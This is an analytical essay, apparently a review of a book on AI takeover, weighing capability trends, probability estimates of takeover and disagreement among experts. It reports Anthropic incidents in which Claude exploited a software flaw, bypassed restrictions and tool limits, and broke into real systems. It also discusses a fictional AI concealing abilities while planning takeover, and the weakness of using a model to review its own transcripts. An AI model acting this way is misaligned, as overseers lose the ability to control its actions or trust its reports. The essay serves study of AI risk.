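In the book's story, Sable becomes able to solve the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, and hides this ability while it prepares to take over. In November 2026, an AI-assisted proof settled the hypothesis, and no takeover followed.

This bears on premise 4, because it shows that an AI can contribute to mathematics of the very highest order without having a route to power. The two abilities are easy to run together because both sound like extreme intelligence. But a proof needs no laboratory, money or allies. Nobody is trying to stop it, an AI can make a thousand wrong attempts without alerting anyone, and a checker can confirm the right one. Someone trying to take over the world has none of these advantages. (Great human mathematicians have not been conspicuous for seizing governments.)

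Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that mathematical ability is enough for a takeover. Sable still needs three years after its night of mathematics, so a few quiet weeks after a real proof are consistent with their story. The convergence claim is about superintelligence, so quiet weeks after a weaker system's proof don't refute that either.

The proof should still change how people read the story. Anyone who found Sable frightening because of its mathematics now has a counterexample, and has to say which other ability would make the difference. The proof also gives a little evidence about premise 2, because the real work produced something everyone can read, whereas Sable concealed what it could do. That is mildly reassuring, though if an AI had concealed a proof, nobody would have noticed.

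### How fast abilities are growing

The best-known measurements bearing on premise 1 come from METR. Its "time horizon" is the length of task that an AI completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, most of which involve software. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If the horizon kept doubling at the reported rate, it would pass 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, in another 22 months.

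The trend seems more reliable than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take people, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error that large, the 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours, but the date when the horizon reaches a working year would shift by only about four months.

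AIs appear to manage much shorter tasks in real work inside companies than on benchmarks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the task lengths at which AIs succeed 80 per cent of the time, and calculates that estimates based on benchmarks are 33 times longer than OpenAI's own figure for real work and 41 times longer than Google's. If the gap stayed at 33 times, AIs would reach a given task length in real work about five doublings, or 18 months, after reaching it on benchmarks. Naam thinks the gap is growing, which would lengthen the delay and make it a mistake to extrapolate from the benchmarks.

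METR also tested AIs' judgement, and they did much worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that AIs designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff found none of them useful. AIs were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on mathematics or code by automatically rewarding correct answers, but they can't automatically check whether a model has chosen a good research direction.

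This matters for premise 4, since a plan to take over the world can't be checked against a known answer either. If judgement continued to lag, AIs might be brilliant at research and hacking but poor at strategy, and such AIs are the most likely to attempt a takeover too early and fail. But the lag might not last. Newsroom America also mentions a heavily redacted METR study from earlier the same month, which suggested that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic.

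### What Claude did on real systems

Evidence about goals is harder to get than evidence about abilities. The most direct recent example is Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), which describes how its model Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have. Claude also got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to escape the limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

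These cases support premise 2 on a small scale, because nobody at Anthropic wanted Claude to do any of this. They also give premise 3 a little support, because Claude got past restrictions in its way, much as you would expect from instrumental convergence. But getting past a paywall to finish a task is very different from wanting power, and none of the four kinds of behaviour involved gathering resources for later.

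Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes more serious incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems four times during security tests. Testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected it to the open internet. The break-ins therefore reveal little about Claude's aims, because it had been given a hacking exercise. They are better evidence about premise 4, since they show that its hacking skills worked on real systems.

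Such incidents can also go unnoticed for months. One of the four happened in January 2026, and Anthropic found it only in August, after an earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. This suggests that serious break-ins are rare, but the search relied on Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts that an automatic scan had picked out. There is no sign that Claude hid anything, but a developer who feared that a model was scheming would want a different reviewer.

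### What the probabilities refer to

Estimates of AI risk differ in the outcome being forecast, the deadline and what the forecaster assumes will happen first, though people often compare them as if they answered the same question.

| Who | Outcome | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2025 | Everyone dies | Somebody builds superintelligence with anything like present methods | Near certainty |
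| MacAskill, 2025 | Existential catastrophe through AI takeover | None | Between 1% and 40% |
| Christiano, 2023 | AI takeover | None | 22% |
| Christiano, 2023 | AI takeover | No policy effort to prevent it | About 50% |
| Christiano, 2023 | Most people die because of a takeover | None | 11% |
| Christiano, 2023 | Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of building powerful AI | None | 46% |
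| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover within one year | None | About 10% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover within three years | AI development continues as fast as possible | About 50% |
| 59 people at a summit on existential risk, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | None | Median 25%, mean 34% |

Christiano's 2023 estimates show why takeover, mass death and damage to humanity's future need to be considered separately. He thought most people would die in about half of takeovers, and that more than half of the risk to humanity's future came from something other than a takeover. He asked readers to treat the numbers as having half a significant figure, and said he might answer 33 per cent one day and 66 the next.

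Christiano's warning in November 2026 sounds like a large change of mind. In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) reports from Toronto that Christiano began his lectures by saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He meant that AIs would be in charge as humans are now, and people would be as powerless to stop them as one person would be to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, but said human self-determination would be over even if they didn't.

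Christiano's figure of "something like a coin flip" applies only if AI development goes on as fast as possible. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) keeps that sort of condition in its headline, but people repeating the figure could easily drop it. The closest figure from 2023 is therefore the 50 per cent he gave for a world that made no policy effort, rather than his overall 22 per cent. By that comparison, the date in his forecast has changed most. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, similarly remarks that, apart from the timing, Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016.

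In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano put the risk of AI takeover in the coming year closer to 10 per cent than 1. He also gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down, and in that case put the risk of takeover significantly above 10 per cent. If nearly all of the 10 per cent risk comes from superintelligence, his figures imply a more than 30 per cent chance (10 divided by 33) that a superintelligence arriving that soon would take over within the year. His estimates don't require him to think that takeover would be nearly certain.

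The survey is harder to interpret because it asked about extinction and disempowerment together, from any cause. One respondent put extinction below 10 per cent but saw a significant chance of disempowerment. Another didn't count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it. Answers ranged from 5 to 95 per cent, and nine of the 59 respondents said 70 per cent or more. The respondents had all come to a summit on existential risk, so they were unlikely to think the risk negligible. An earlier forecasting tournament drew on a wider group, whose estimates of the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 mostly fell between about one in a million and 37 per cent.

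It can also be hard to tell from an unconditional estimate whether someone agrees with Yudkowsky. Suppose someone is 95 per cent sure that a superintelligence built with present methods would end human control, but thinks there is only a 30 per cent chance that anyone will build one this century. That person would put the risk at about 29 per cent, close to the middle of the survey's answers. Someone who thought superintelligence was inevitable but gave people a 71 per cent chance of keeping control would reach the same number, and would reject the convergence claim.

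Estimates of the chance of takeover likewise have to be combined with estimates of what would follow to give a chance of extinction. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, gave about a 35 per cent chance of AI takeover within ten years. He mostly agreed with his colleague Greenblatt's estimates of what would follow a takeover, which included a 25 per cent chance that everyone would die. Multiplying the two gives about a 9 per cent chance of extinction.

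### High risk without near-certainty

The philosopher William MacAskill said he was disappointed by the book's arguments. Rob Bensinger of MIRI took him to be fairly content with how AI was going, and accused him of more or less telling governments to sit back and let it happen. MacAskill denied this. He said he thought the situation was crazy, wanted the world to have the option of slowing AI down, and considered the risk of takeover high but not extremely high, giving 1 to 40 per cent as an example of what he meant. He had elsewhere put his own estimate between 1 and 10 per cent.

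Shlegeris thought Bensinger had mistaken a critic of one argument for an optimist about the outcome. Bensinger accepted that he had been overconfident, though he still felt that MacAskill had played down his worries. He added that MIRI cared far more about getting governments to act than about whether the risk was 20 to 50 per cent or higher. Shlegeris answered that the stronger claim was central to the book, so reviewers could fairly judge the book on it.

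Both men have a point, but the gap between their estimates is still worth debating because it affects which measures people support. Someone who thought that modest measures, such as better monitoring and more safety research, could cut the risk from 30 per cent to 20 would put a lot of effort into them, while someone who thought they would cut it from 99 per cent to 98 would see little point in anything except a ban. MacAskill fears that people who hear only about a ban will either give up or support concentrating AI development in a few hands, which could help a human group seize power.

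MacAskill also asks how anyone can be so sure that today's safety work will be insufficient, even with help from AIs and extra time gained by restraining them. A reader asked in response how anyone could be sure that it would be enough. But MacAskill doesn't need to be sure of that. Someone who puts the risk at 40 per cent thinks the work may very well fail, and only someone near 0 or 100 per cent has to explain where their confidence comes from.

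### Where the reasoning diverges

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for where optimists and pessimists disagree. They took 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, used several language models to break the guests' arguments about AI risk into premises, and compared the arguments in pairs. On existential risk, they found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones, which produced 7,526 pairs of arguments that contradicted each other.

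Between an average pair of people, 40 per cent of the basic disagreements were about what causes what, 26 per cent about forecasts, 19 per cent about current facts, and 11 per cent about values. Current facts made up a larger share, about 39 per cent, of the premises people used. The sample consists of podcast guests, and people don't always state their real reasons, but hardly anyone in this debate seems unconcerned about extinction.

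Koçak and colleagues illustrate this with Yampolskiy and the AI pioneer Yann LeCun. LeCun expects superintelligence to emerge gradually and new techniques to spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. He also expects people to have AI assistants that block manipulative AIs as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because such control would require the most complex software ever written to run without a bug for a century or more. Their underlying disagreement is about whether AI will arrive slowly enough for safety work to keep up, and whether people could recover from a catastrophic failure.

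The dispute about speed should narrow as more measurements like METR's come in. Whether people could recover is harder to settle in advance. LeCun can point to past failures that people survived, but Yampolskiy can answer that none involved an opponent more capable than all of humanity.
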